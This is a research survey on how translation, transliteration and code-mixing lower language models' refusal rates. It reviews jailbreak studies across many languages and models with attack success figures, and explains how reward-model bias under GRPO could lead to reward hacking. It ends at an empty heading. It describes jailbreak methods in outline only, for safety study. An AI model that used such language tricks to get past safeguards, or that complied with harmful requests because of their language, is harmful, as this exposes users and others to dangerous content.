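# Language switching and code-mixing as a route to reward hacking and jailbreaks

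## What are language switching and code-mixing, and how could they affect a model's safety?

Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages within one sentence or message. Many bilingual people do it every day, but AI language models sometimes treat a mixed sentence, or a sentence in a less common language, differently from its English equivalent. Gupta, Bhogal and Ghosh (2024), in *Multilingual Controlled Generation And Gold-Standard-Agnostic Evaluation of Code-Mixed Sentences*, give a harmless sentence in English, in Hindi and in a mix of the two. In the third row, the Hindi is written in Latin letters.

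| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | The questions are of four types |
| Hindi | प्रश्न चार प्रकार के होते हैं |
| Hindi in Latin letters | prashn chaar prakaar ke hote hain |
| Hindi-English mix | questions chaar types ke hote hain |

The step from English to Hindi is translation, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. The step from Hindi to Hindi in Latin letters is transliteration, which means writing a language in a script other than its usual one. The last row is code-mixing. Language switching means changing languages between sentences, turns or steps of reasoning, as when someone asks a question in English and follows up in Hindi.

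Researchers define "code-switching" and "code-mixing" differently. In *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) use "code-switching" for changing languages between sentences and "code-mixing" for combining them within a clause. In *A Two-Way Street*, Mazumder and Anil (2026) treat the two as one phenomenon and note that much of the literature does the same. A paper on "code-switching" may therefore be about either.

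Mixing follows rules. The example uses Hindi grammar with two English words, so linguists call Hindi the matrix language and English the embedded language. Simply swapping in an English word often breaks the grammar. "He plays" is "Vaha khelta hai" in Hindi, but "Vaha plays hai" is ungrammatical. Gupta, Bhogal and Ghosh point out that the correct mixed form is "Vaha play karta hai", which adds a Hindi verb to carry the ending. Scripts can mix too. In *COMI-LINGUA*, a large Hindi-English dataset, Sheth, Beniwal and Singh (2025) quote a sentence about tomorrow's trip to the office in which most of the Hindi words are written in Latin letters, while the English words "office" and "traffic" are written in Devanagari, the usual script of Hindi.

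Language switching and code-mixing are common. Sheth and colleagues cite a figure that more than half of the world's population speaks at least two languages. In India, many people fluent in both Hindi and English speak a mixture called Hinglish in informal settings, so someone who writes to a chatbot in Hinglish is probably writing as they would to a friend.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, so it receives the four rows of the table as four different token sequences. How well it connects them depends largely on its training text. A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, which researchers often measure by the language's share of web pages. Mazumder and Anil observe that mixed text can be scarce even when text in both of its languages is plentiful. A model that is good at Hindi and English may therefore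 still be worse at Hinglish.

Testing whether a model reacts to a request's form or its content requires holding the content fixed. *BanglaShield* (2026), a benchmark of safe and harmful prompts, presents each of 2,049 test items in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in code-mixed form, with the same safety label for all three. An automatic procedure creates the mixed versions by replacing Bangla words with aligned translations. It does not reproduce the grammar of natural mixing, so a model's problems with these prompts may not carry over exactly to what people write.

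### How a model learns to answer, to refuse and to score well

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows this with a pretrained Llama model. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with loosely related facts and scraps of web text. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

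That further training begins with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses to example requests. Preference training usually follows and teaches the model which of several responses is better. At these stages, developers also include harmful requests in the data and train the model to refuse them. Many products add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content.

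What the model learns from the refusal data is less certain. In 2023 several chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program. Lambert attributes such refusals to too much weight on individual words and, in part, to deployment settings such as the system prompt. If a model can refuse a request because of an English word that is harmless in context, it may also fail to refuse a harmful request phrased in unfamiliar words, though this is only a suspicion until someone tests it in other languages.

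The last stage is reinforcement learning. At this stage researchers call the model the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The policy produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a reward model, which is trained to score answers numerically, usually from examples in which one answer is preferable to another. It can also come from an AI judge, a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. For mathematics and similar tasks, it can come from an answer checker, or verifier, which is a program that compares a final answer with a known correct one.

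A single pipeline can combine answer checkers, reward models and AI judges. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used an answer checker for mathematics and two reward models for general requests. The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the two answers in random order. The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Any bias in the AI judge can pass into the helpfulness reward model, and from there into the policy.

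DeepSeek-R1's training used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that scores each output against others for the same prompt. The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt, 16 in DeepSeek-R1's case. The answers receive rewards r₁ to r_G, and GRPO then computes an advantage A for each answer i:

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)**

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

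Suppose that a reward model adds a small fixed bonus to every answer in English. If all the answers in a group are in English, the bonus raises each reward and the mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean in the formula removes it. The bonus affects training only if the group also contains answers in other languages, and then even a tiny bonus can have a large effect. Take four answers of equal quality, two in English with a reward of 0.71 and two in Hindi with a reward of 0.69. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the English answers get an advantage of +1 and the Hindi answers −1. Rewards of 0.80 and 0.60 would give the same advantages, even though the gap is ten times as large. In real groups, answers also vary in quality, which weakens the effect.

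Lambert describes the general problem that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose answers receive nearly equal rewards. One variant of GRPO omits the division. In the example, the advantages would then be 0.01 and 0.10 in size, in proportion to the bias. However, omitting the division also weakens the signal from hard prompts that only a few of the answers solve.

Reward hacking means gaining a high score by exploiting a fault in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r\*(x, y) for what the developer wants from output y to prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the reward the developer can compute. Hacking occurs when training makes outputs that score well on r̃ more likely while r\* gets worse. By this definition, a drift from Hindi to English that raises the score is a hack if the user asked in Hindi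 and reads no English, because r\* falls. It may not be a hack if the user is bilingual, since the two answers may be equally useful.

Faults in a reward tend to matter most for outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization pushes the policy towards such outputs, where the score is least reliable. Lambert gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. Because of this danger, DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks at all. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. Text in a low-resource language, or in an unusual mixture of languages, is a plausible example of a rare output, but researchers would need to measure whether reward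 models misjudge it.

### The input route and the output route

Language can cause safety failures through a model's input or its output. On the input side, a user writes in a language, script or mixture in which the model refuses less reliably, and the model complies with a request that it would refuse in English. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse, whatever the user's intent. An attacker may choose a language because the model refuses less reliably in it, while another user may make the same harmful request in the language they speak at home, and the model fails in the same way.

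This route changes only the request, so it needs no training run. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that translation into a lower-resource language raises the rate of unsafe responses. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues call safeguards aligned on English data brittle. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that researchers count as answered. Researchers differ in what they count. Some separate the share of requests that get any relevant response from the share of those responses that are harmful. This distinction matters when a model replies in broken or confused text.

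On the output side, the policy writes in a form that the reward scores incorrectly, and training then reinforces that behaviour. This can happen with harmless prompts, such as school mathematics problems or requests for a poem. A reward model may overrate fluent-looking nonsense in a language it handles badly, or underrate a sound answer in that language and so drive the policy away from it. AI judges can make the same errors. Wang and colleagues write that rewards from such a judge inherit its "blind spots and linguistic biases". Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues advise calibrating judges against the ratings of bilingual people, because judges may otherwise favour fluent text in a single language.

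Researchers studying language switching need a rule for when an output has changed language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts a switch at the first word token in the new language and ignores formulas and computer code, which speakers of all languages share. Without that exception, a Chinese solution full of equations would count as mixed. Even a correct count doesn't show why the model switched. If an answer checker compares only the final answer, the score doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning, so a model trained with it may mix languages even though the reward never directly favoured mixing.

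Uneven supervision across languages could contribute to both reward hacking and jailbreaks. The general-domain queries in DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data, for instance, were predominantly in Chinese and English. If a developer's refusal examples and preference labels come mostly from the same few languages, the model's refusals and the reward model's scores have to generalize to other languages with little guidance. Both may fail to generalize, perhaps in the same languages.

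However, evidence for one route does not establish the other, even when they share a cause. A study that finds more harmful compliance in Zulu tests a finished model, so it cannot show whether any reward ever favoured Zulu. The model may comply because its training lacked refusal examples in Zulu. Conversely, a reward model that underrates good Bengali answers may have no effect on refusals, and it will not change the language of the policy's answers if the policy never writes Bengali during training. To establish the output route, a researcher has to show that the reward is wrong for a given language and that training on that reward changed what the policy writes.

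Errors in the safety reward model could link reward hacking to jailbreaks. If the reward model wrongly labels harmful answers in some language as safe, reinforcement learning could teach the policy to comply with harmful requests in that language. Users could then jailbreak the policy by writing their prompts in that language. Demonstrating this would require measuring the safety reward model's errors in that language and the policy's refusal rates in it before and after training.

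## Do models still refuse less reliably outside English?

In 2023, two research groups found that OpenAI's models refused harmful requests almost every time in English but much less often in languages with little text on the web. Both groups translated each request entirely into one language. Mixing languages or scripts within a request can cause further problems.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions in English, into twelve languages. Human annotators recorded whether GPT-4 engaged with each request, refused it or gave an unclear reply. GPT-4 engaged with just under 1% of the requests in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. In the eight of these languages with the most training text, the rate ranged from 0.6% in Italian, slightly below English, to 13% in Bengali.

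The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 79%. That figure counts a request as answered if GPT-4 engaged with it in at least one of four low-resource languages, so it applies to an attacker who tries all four. An attacker who used only Zulu would get an answer 53% of the time. In Hmong, GPT-4 engaged with 29% of the requests and refused only 5%. The other two thirds of its replies were unclear, often because it just named the language or translated the request into English. The lower engagement rate in Hmong is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 was safer in Hmong than in Zulu.

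*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine other languages. It grouped those nine languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. High-resource languages have a share above 1%, low-resource languages have a share below 0.1%, and medium-resource languages fall in between. The table gives the percentage of plain requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged over the three languages in each group.

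| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

The averages combine very different rates. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 28% of the requests in Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers but little text on the web. GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 12.7%, close to what Yong and colleagues found with different requests.

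Deng and colleagues then placed a popular jailbreak prompt, in English, in front of each request. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 72% of the English requests and, on average, 81% of those in other languages. GPT-4's rates were 28% and 41%. The jailbreak prompt raised the rates more than the change of language did. When the researchers translated the jailbreak prompt as well, GPT-3.5's average outside English fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. The researchers suspect that the model no longer fully understood the prompt.

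*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) cites 83.49% as GPT-3.5's harmful response rate for plain translated requests in Swahili in the 2023 experiments. That figure almost certainly comes from the tests with the added jailbreak prompt. On plain requests, the three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) averaged 14.92%, so their rates sum to 44.76%. Subtracting Bengali's 28.25% leaves 16.51% for Swahili and Javanese together, so the Swahili rate was at most about 16.5%.

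### Four African languages, in single requests and in conversations

Marx and Dunaiski tested Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu on seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. The paper appeared in May 2026, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now several generations old.

On single translated requests, only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10%, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The authors conclude that translation alone no longer gets past the safeguards of commercial models. Compared with a true 2023 rate of at most 16.5%, the improvement in Swahili is modest for most of the models and very small for DeepSeek-V3. The new rates look like a dramatic drop only when compared with 83.49%.

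The test also used only 47 requests, so one extra harmful answer raises a model's rate by about two percentage points. The researchers had translated each request into the target language and back, and kept only those that came through unusually well. English had the lowest rate of harmful answers for every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). A test of this size could easily miss a gap of a few points, so it does not show that the gap has closed.

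Longer conversations gave very different results. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a collection of multi-turn English jailbreaks by human testers. They machine-translated the user's messages and sent them one after another. In a separate test on three of the models, native speakers improved the opening message and then continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The table gives the average percentage of conversations that ended in harmful content.

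| Language | Machine-translated messages | Native speaker in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 (original messages) | 88.1 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 |

In these conversations, the models produced harmful output most often in English and Afrikaans. This is partly because the collection included only conversations that had already worked as jailbreaks in English. It is also partly because the models understood Xhosa and Zulu less well and produced more gibberish and unrelated text in those languages, which does not count as harmful but is not evidence of better safeguards.

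The authors conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, because success rates rose when native speakers took over. However, the native speakers could also adapt their approach to the model's replies, whereas the machine-translated messages were fixed. Individual skill mattered too, as success rates among the three Zulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%. The experiment shows that the machine-translated figures for Xhosa and Zulu underestimate what a fluent speaker could achieve, but not how much of the rise is due to better translation.

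### Separating the model, the request and the language

If a model answers more harmful requests in Swahili than in English, it may have a general weakness in Swahili, or a few requests may have changed meaning in translation. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate such causes with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the students are language models, and a correct answer is a safe response.

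The researchers tested 16 closed models from five developers, mostly small, fast versions from 2024 and 2025. They ran most of them at four levels of output randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration received the MultiJail requests ten times in each of the ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of 300 and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether a response was safe in 93% and 97% of cases, respectively.

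| Models | Configurations | Failure rate over all languages | Configurations that failed most in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (3 Haiku, Haiku 4.5) | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
| GPT (4o-mini, 4.1-mini, 4.1-nano) | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Gemini (2.0 Flash to 3 Flash preview) | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok (4 Fast, 4.1 Fast) | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |

To explain these failures, Zhang and colleagues model the probability that model j responds safely to request i in language l:

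**P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])**

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The first pair of round brackets contains the model's ability to respond safely, and the second contains the difficulty of doing so.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | How safe model j is in general |
| δⱼₗ | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) model j is in language l, relative to English |
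| βᵢ | How hard request i is to handle safely in English |
| γₗ | The extra difficulty of language l for every model and request |
| τᵢₗ | The extra difficulty of request i in language l, beyond γₗ |
| αᵢ | How sharply request i separates safer models from less safe ones |

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. In an invented example with θ = 2, β = 0.5 and α = 2, the model responds safely in English with probability σ(2 × 1.5) = 0.95, so it fails about 5% of the time. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of γ = 0.2 and this model has a particular weakness there, with δ = −0.3, the probability drops to σ(2 × 1.0) = 0.88, and the model fails 12% of the time. If this one request is also unusually hard in Swahili, with τ = 1.5, the probability drops to σ(2 × −0.5) = 0.27, and the model fails 73% of the time. A developer who saw only the average rate for Swahili would not know whether to improve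 the model's Swahili training generally or to look at a few particular requests.

The responses alone cannot determine all of these values. If γ for Swahili goes up by 0.1 and every τ for Swahili goes down by 0.1, the predictions stay the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ values close to zero as anchors. In simulations, this procedure worked well when some requests were harder outside English and others were easier. When half of the requests were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were among the harder requests, slightly worse than picking at random. In the real data, 59% of the estimated gaps were towards harder and 41% towards easier, which is much closer to the favourable case. But these estimates depend on the anchors, so the result is only partly reassuring.

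With the anchors in place, 44% of the non-anchor requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve theft, weapons and other physical harms. Repeated runs also varied more in low-resource languages, where a model would refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. A test that sends each request only once can miss this variation.

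Some of the largest gaps come from translation errors in the test. In the Bengali version of MultiJail, a question about how to hot-wire a car was mistranslated as how to warm one. A model that complies may reveal nothing useful for stealing a car, but this request has one of the highest τ values in the study. Native speakers who checked 945 of the translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11%. Across all requests, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations don't account for the general pattern.

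That result seems to conflict with Marx and Dunaiski, who found correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and jailbreak success, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the worse translations in MultiJail, most of which are good, were harder to handle safely. Marx and Dunaiski machine-translated whole conversations, where one garbled message can disrupt everything that follows. A bad translation can also raise the measured success rate by hiding the harmful meaning from the model, which then complies, or lower it by leaving the model unable to produce anything harmful.

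### When English is the weakest language

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations in the item response study failed most often in English. The Grok models account for most of these. They failed on 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was widest in the versions that answer without a reasoning step, which failed on 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions failed on 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali.

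Failure to understand the requests doesn't seem to explain why Grok looked safer in low-resource languages such as Bengali and Javanese than in English. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to label Grok's responses in English and three low-resource languages that showed a failure to understand the language. These made up 4% of responses in Javanese and under 2% in each of the other three languages. Removing them raised the safety failure rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still six points below the rate in English. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and responses, and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource languages.

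This rules out plain incomprehension as the main cause for Grok, but partial incomprehension remains possible. The labelling instructions count every refusal as a sign of understanding, so a model that half-understood a request and refused out of caution would pass the check. The check also covers only Grok, not the DeepSeek and Claude configurations that failed most in English.

Counting all 22 configurations overstates how widespread the reversal is, because configurations of the same model behave alike. When only one configuration per model is counted, 6 of 16 models failed most in English. Using English as the reference language made little difference to the result. When the researchers refitted the formula with each of the other nine languages as the reference, 19 to 22 configurations still came out least safe in English.

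They also repeated the test on XSafety, a different set of harmful requests, with 53 of the configurations. Again 22 failed most in English, but eight Grok configurations dropped out of that group and eight GPT configurations joined it. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of MultiJail, though whether a particular model is weakest in English may depend on the set of requests.

Zhang and colleagues do not identify a mechanism for the reversal. They suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently, which would fit the differences between model families. Another possibility is that the test requests work best in English because people wrote them in English. The researchers doubt this because all the models received the same requests and only some models showed the reversal.

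### How jailbreaks change the order of languages

Most of the single-request results so far concern plain requests. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compares plain requests with two existing jailbreak methods, in ten languages and on six models. One method restates a request in formal logic, and the other wraps it in a fixed prompt that discourages refusal. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. The table covers plain requests and the fixed prompt, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. For each model, it gives the percentage of harmful answers in English and in the worst of the other nine languages. Picking the worst of nine exaggerates the typical gap, but it shows how often a model gives harmful answers in its weakest language.

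| Model | Plain, English | Plain, worst other language | Fixed prompt, English | Fixed prompt, worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 8.0 (Bengali) | 15.0 | 82.0 (Bengali) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 (Swahili) | 0.0 | 47.5 (Swahili) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 49.5 (Telugu) | 47.5 | 92.0 (Turkish) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 54.0 (Bengali) | 94.5 | 98.0 (German) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 39.5 (Swahili) | 99.5 | 99.0 (German) |
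| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 47.5 (Telugu) | 99.0 | 96.5 (three languages) |

On plain requests, the open models from Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen) had gaps as large as those of 2023, while the two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, had small gaps or none. The fixed prompt reversed this pattern. It defeated three of the four open models almost completely in English, so they could do little worse in other languages. The closed models mostly withstood it in English but failed badly in some other languages. Claude often identified the prompt as a trick in English but complied with 44% of the same requests in Turkish. A closed model can therefore seem equally safe in all languages on plain requests but have a large gap under attack.

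The logic method changed the safety ranking of the languages again. Averaged over models, English was the safest language on plain requests and the least safe with the logic method. Telugu was among the least safe on plain requests but the safest under both jailbreaks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at following unusual instructions in languages they know well, including instructions meant to get around their safety training. Deng and colleagues had given much the same explanation for why their jailbreak prompt worked less well when translated.

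Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, found a similar effect in a September 2026 pilot. Requiring a non-English answer lowered the success of a different jailbreak in 11 of 12 conditions. The pilot tested two Gemini models with 30 requests per condition.

Atil and colleagues also tested two defences. The first is a prompt that tells the model to check its own answer. With GPT-4o, this cut the success of the fixed prompt from 15% to about 0.5% in English, but only from 82% to about 25% in Bengali. With Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the rate of harmful answers to plain English requests from 11.5% to 27.5%. The second defence is a small guard model that screens the answers. The researchers trained it on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests, and it also worked well on answers that followed a jailbreak. But on the other models' answers to plain requests, nearly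 half of its alarms were false.

### English and Spanish, with human raters

Models can also refuse more reliably in another language than in English when both languages have plenty of training text. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish on four models between October 2025 and January 2026. The authors, who work at the data annotation company Appen, used 363 attack scenarios that English-speaking testers had written for an earlier study, each with a text-only version and one with an image. Two native speakers translated the scenarios into Spanish and a third reviewed them. Nine native speakers of each language then rated the responses for harm, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack.

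| Model | US English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% |

Each language had its own panel of raters, so the comparison reflects differences between the panels as well as between the models' answers. If the Spanish-speaking panel was more tolerant, the Spanish rates would be too low. Ford and colleagues reply that a uniform difference in tolerance would move every model in the same direction, whereas Qwen Omni moved the opposite way. The panels therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, but the size of any single gap remains uncertain. All four models could be somewhat worse in Spanish than the reported rates indicate.

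Translation may also have weakened the attacks themselves. Role-play attacks, which depend heavily on tone and wording, weakened the most, with odds of success in Spanish less than half those in English. Attacks built around a harmful image became more effective in Spanish. The authors take this contrast as evidence that safety training handles wording and images through separate mechanisms, but testing closed models in two languages can't show what happens inside them. The change in ranking is more useful to someone choosing a model, since the least safe of the four was Pixtral Large in English but Qwen Omni in Spanish.

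### Where the gap persists, has shrunk or reverses

Comparing two of these studies gives the clearest evidence that the gap has shrunk. Yong and colleagues and Atil and colleagues both tested the 520 AdvBench requests in Bengali, Arabic and Chinese. GPT-4 answered 13.3% of the Bengali requests in 2023, and its successor GPT-4o answered 0.8%. The rate fell from 3.7% to 0.2% in Arabic and from 2.7% to 0.2% in Chinese. People graded the 2023 answers, while GPT-4o graded the later ones, including its own, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Most of the 2023 gap has probably gone for plain requests to a leading closed model in a widely spoken language.

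The gap between English and other languages persists in open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.7% of AdvBench requests in English and 51.9% of the same requests in Bengali. This result still matters despite the model's age, because people can keep running an open model indefinitely without any safeguards a developer adds to its own service. The gap also persists in closed models under some jailbreaks, as GPT-4o's 82% in Bengali shows. It reverses in the Grok models on MultiJail, in GPT-5 and Pixtral Large on Spanish attacks, and in the translated conversations, although much of that last reversal reflects garbled text.

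All of this evidence is about models older than those described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, but a model can have a high overall rate and a serious weakness in one language. For example, a model that fails on 1% of requests in each of nine languages and on 20% in a tenth has an average failure rate of only 2.9% across all ten.

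The evidence is least certain for the languages with the least text. GPT-4's refusals failed more often in Zulu than in any other language Yong and colleagues tried. The item response study and the ten-language jailbreak test both left Zulu out, and Marx and Dunaiski tested it with only 47 single requests. None of these studies retested Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani.

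## What changes when a request mixes languages or scripts?

Nearly all the tests so far used requests written in one language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared translation with three other ways of altering a request. They took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and used GPT-5.4 to write a harmless counterpart for each, with the same structure and length. They then altered both versions in all four ways in each of 18 languages, which gave 55,440 prompts.

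| Alteration | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Translation | Translated the whole request |
| Code-mixing | Translated only the words that differ between the harmful request and its harmless counterpart, and left the rest in English |
| Transliteration | Translated the whole request, then rewrote it in Latin letters (or in Cyrillic for Romance languages such as French) |
| Repeated translation | Translated the request, translated it back into English, and translated it again |

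Google Translate produced all of the non-English text. The mixed prompts insert translated words into an English sentence, which is not how most bilingual people mix languages.

The researchers tested three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They sorted the languages into four tiers by amount of training data. English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French are in the top tier, and Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese are in the bottom. They defined attack success rate as the share of harmful requests that a model did not refuse.

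With plain translation, Llama's rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the two lowest tiers, and reached 97% to 100% in Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba. In the bottom tier, Qwen averaged about 55% and Aya about 35%. The authors say refusals drop sharply between the second and third tiers, but this depends partly on how they grouped the languages. They put Swahili, where Qwen's rate was 96% and Aya's 95%, in the third tier, although Deng and colleagues classed it as low-resource.

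Transliteration into Latin letters had its largest effect on languages normally written in other scripts. In Hindi, Llama's rate was 15% after translation, 48% after repeated translation and 99% after transliteration. Its rates for transliterated Korean and Chinese were 99% and 97%, although both languages have plenty of training text.

Code-mixing rates varied less across tiers and were moderate to high in all of them. Llama's rates in Yoruba and Zulu were 82% and 85%, somewhat lower than with translation. Aya's rate was 62% in both, well above its 35% average for translation in that tier. One reason for the smaller variation may be that much of a mixed prompt stays in English, whichever language supplies the other words.

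The transliteration results for languages that already use Latin letters are harder to believe. Rewriting Scottish Gaelic in Latin letters should change little except the accents, so Qwen's rates after translation and transliteration should be nearly equal, but they were 90% and 0%. Yoruba has the same problem, with rates of 75% and 0%. Ifebi and colleagues also report that transliterated Russian put Qwen 48 points below its English rate, which is possible only if Qwen failed to refuse at least 48% of the English requests. The claim that transliteration is harmless for Latin-script languages depends on these figures, but the high rates for Hindi, Korean and Chinese don't.

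The study's method of counting successes is a more general problem. The researchers translated each response into English and counted it as a success unless WildGuard, a guard model, classified it as a refusal. They first removed responses that were very short, garbled or in an unexpected language, but a fluent but irrelevant answer would pass this filter. Code-mixing makes such answers more likely, because the translated words are the ones that make the request harmful. A model that doesn't know those words in Zulu may write an innocent letter when the user asked for a threatening one, and the study would count that letter as a successful attack.

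### Mixing up to ten languages at once

An older study, *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024), scored harm and refusal separately, so it shows how much this rule can inflate the rates. Yoo, Yang and Lee gave GPT-4o each MultiJail request in all ten languages and asked it to combine the versions into one. The mixed requests contained 7.8 languages on average and are unlike anything a bilingual person would write.

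The researchers tested ten models in May and June 2024, again with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives percentages for six of them. The last column is the share of responses to mixed requests that contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Javanese | Harmful, mixed | No refusal phrase, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 45.8 |
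| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 28.6 | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 20.5 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 47.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 37.2 | 43.2 | 46.2 |

Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success would raise Claude 3 Sonnet's rate from 3% to 33% but hardly change Qwen's, so the inflation can differ greatly between models. WildGuard doesn't detect refusals in exactly the same way, so these figures can't be used to correct the Minionese rates, but they are a good reason to doubt that Llama's 100% rate in Yoruba means every answer was harmful.

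The paper's abstract gives the rise in attack success over English as 46.7%, but in the table the rate roughly doubled or more for all six models. The figure may be a mistake, since 46.7% is also Qwen's attack success rate on mixed requests. Compared with Javanese alone, mixing added between 5 and 11 points for every model except Claude. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude did well because the MultiJail requests come largely from a dataset that Anthropic published and may have used in training.

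In further tests on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded more often as the researchers added languages and when the mix included low-resource languages. Even two languages worked better than one. Mixing languages also reduced comprehension, with GPT-4o giving a relevant response to 89% of the harmful requests in English but only 67% of the mixed ones.

### Mixed speech

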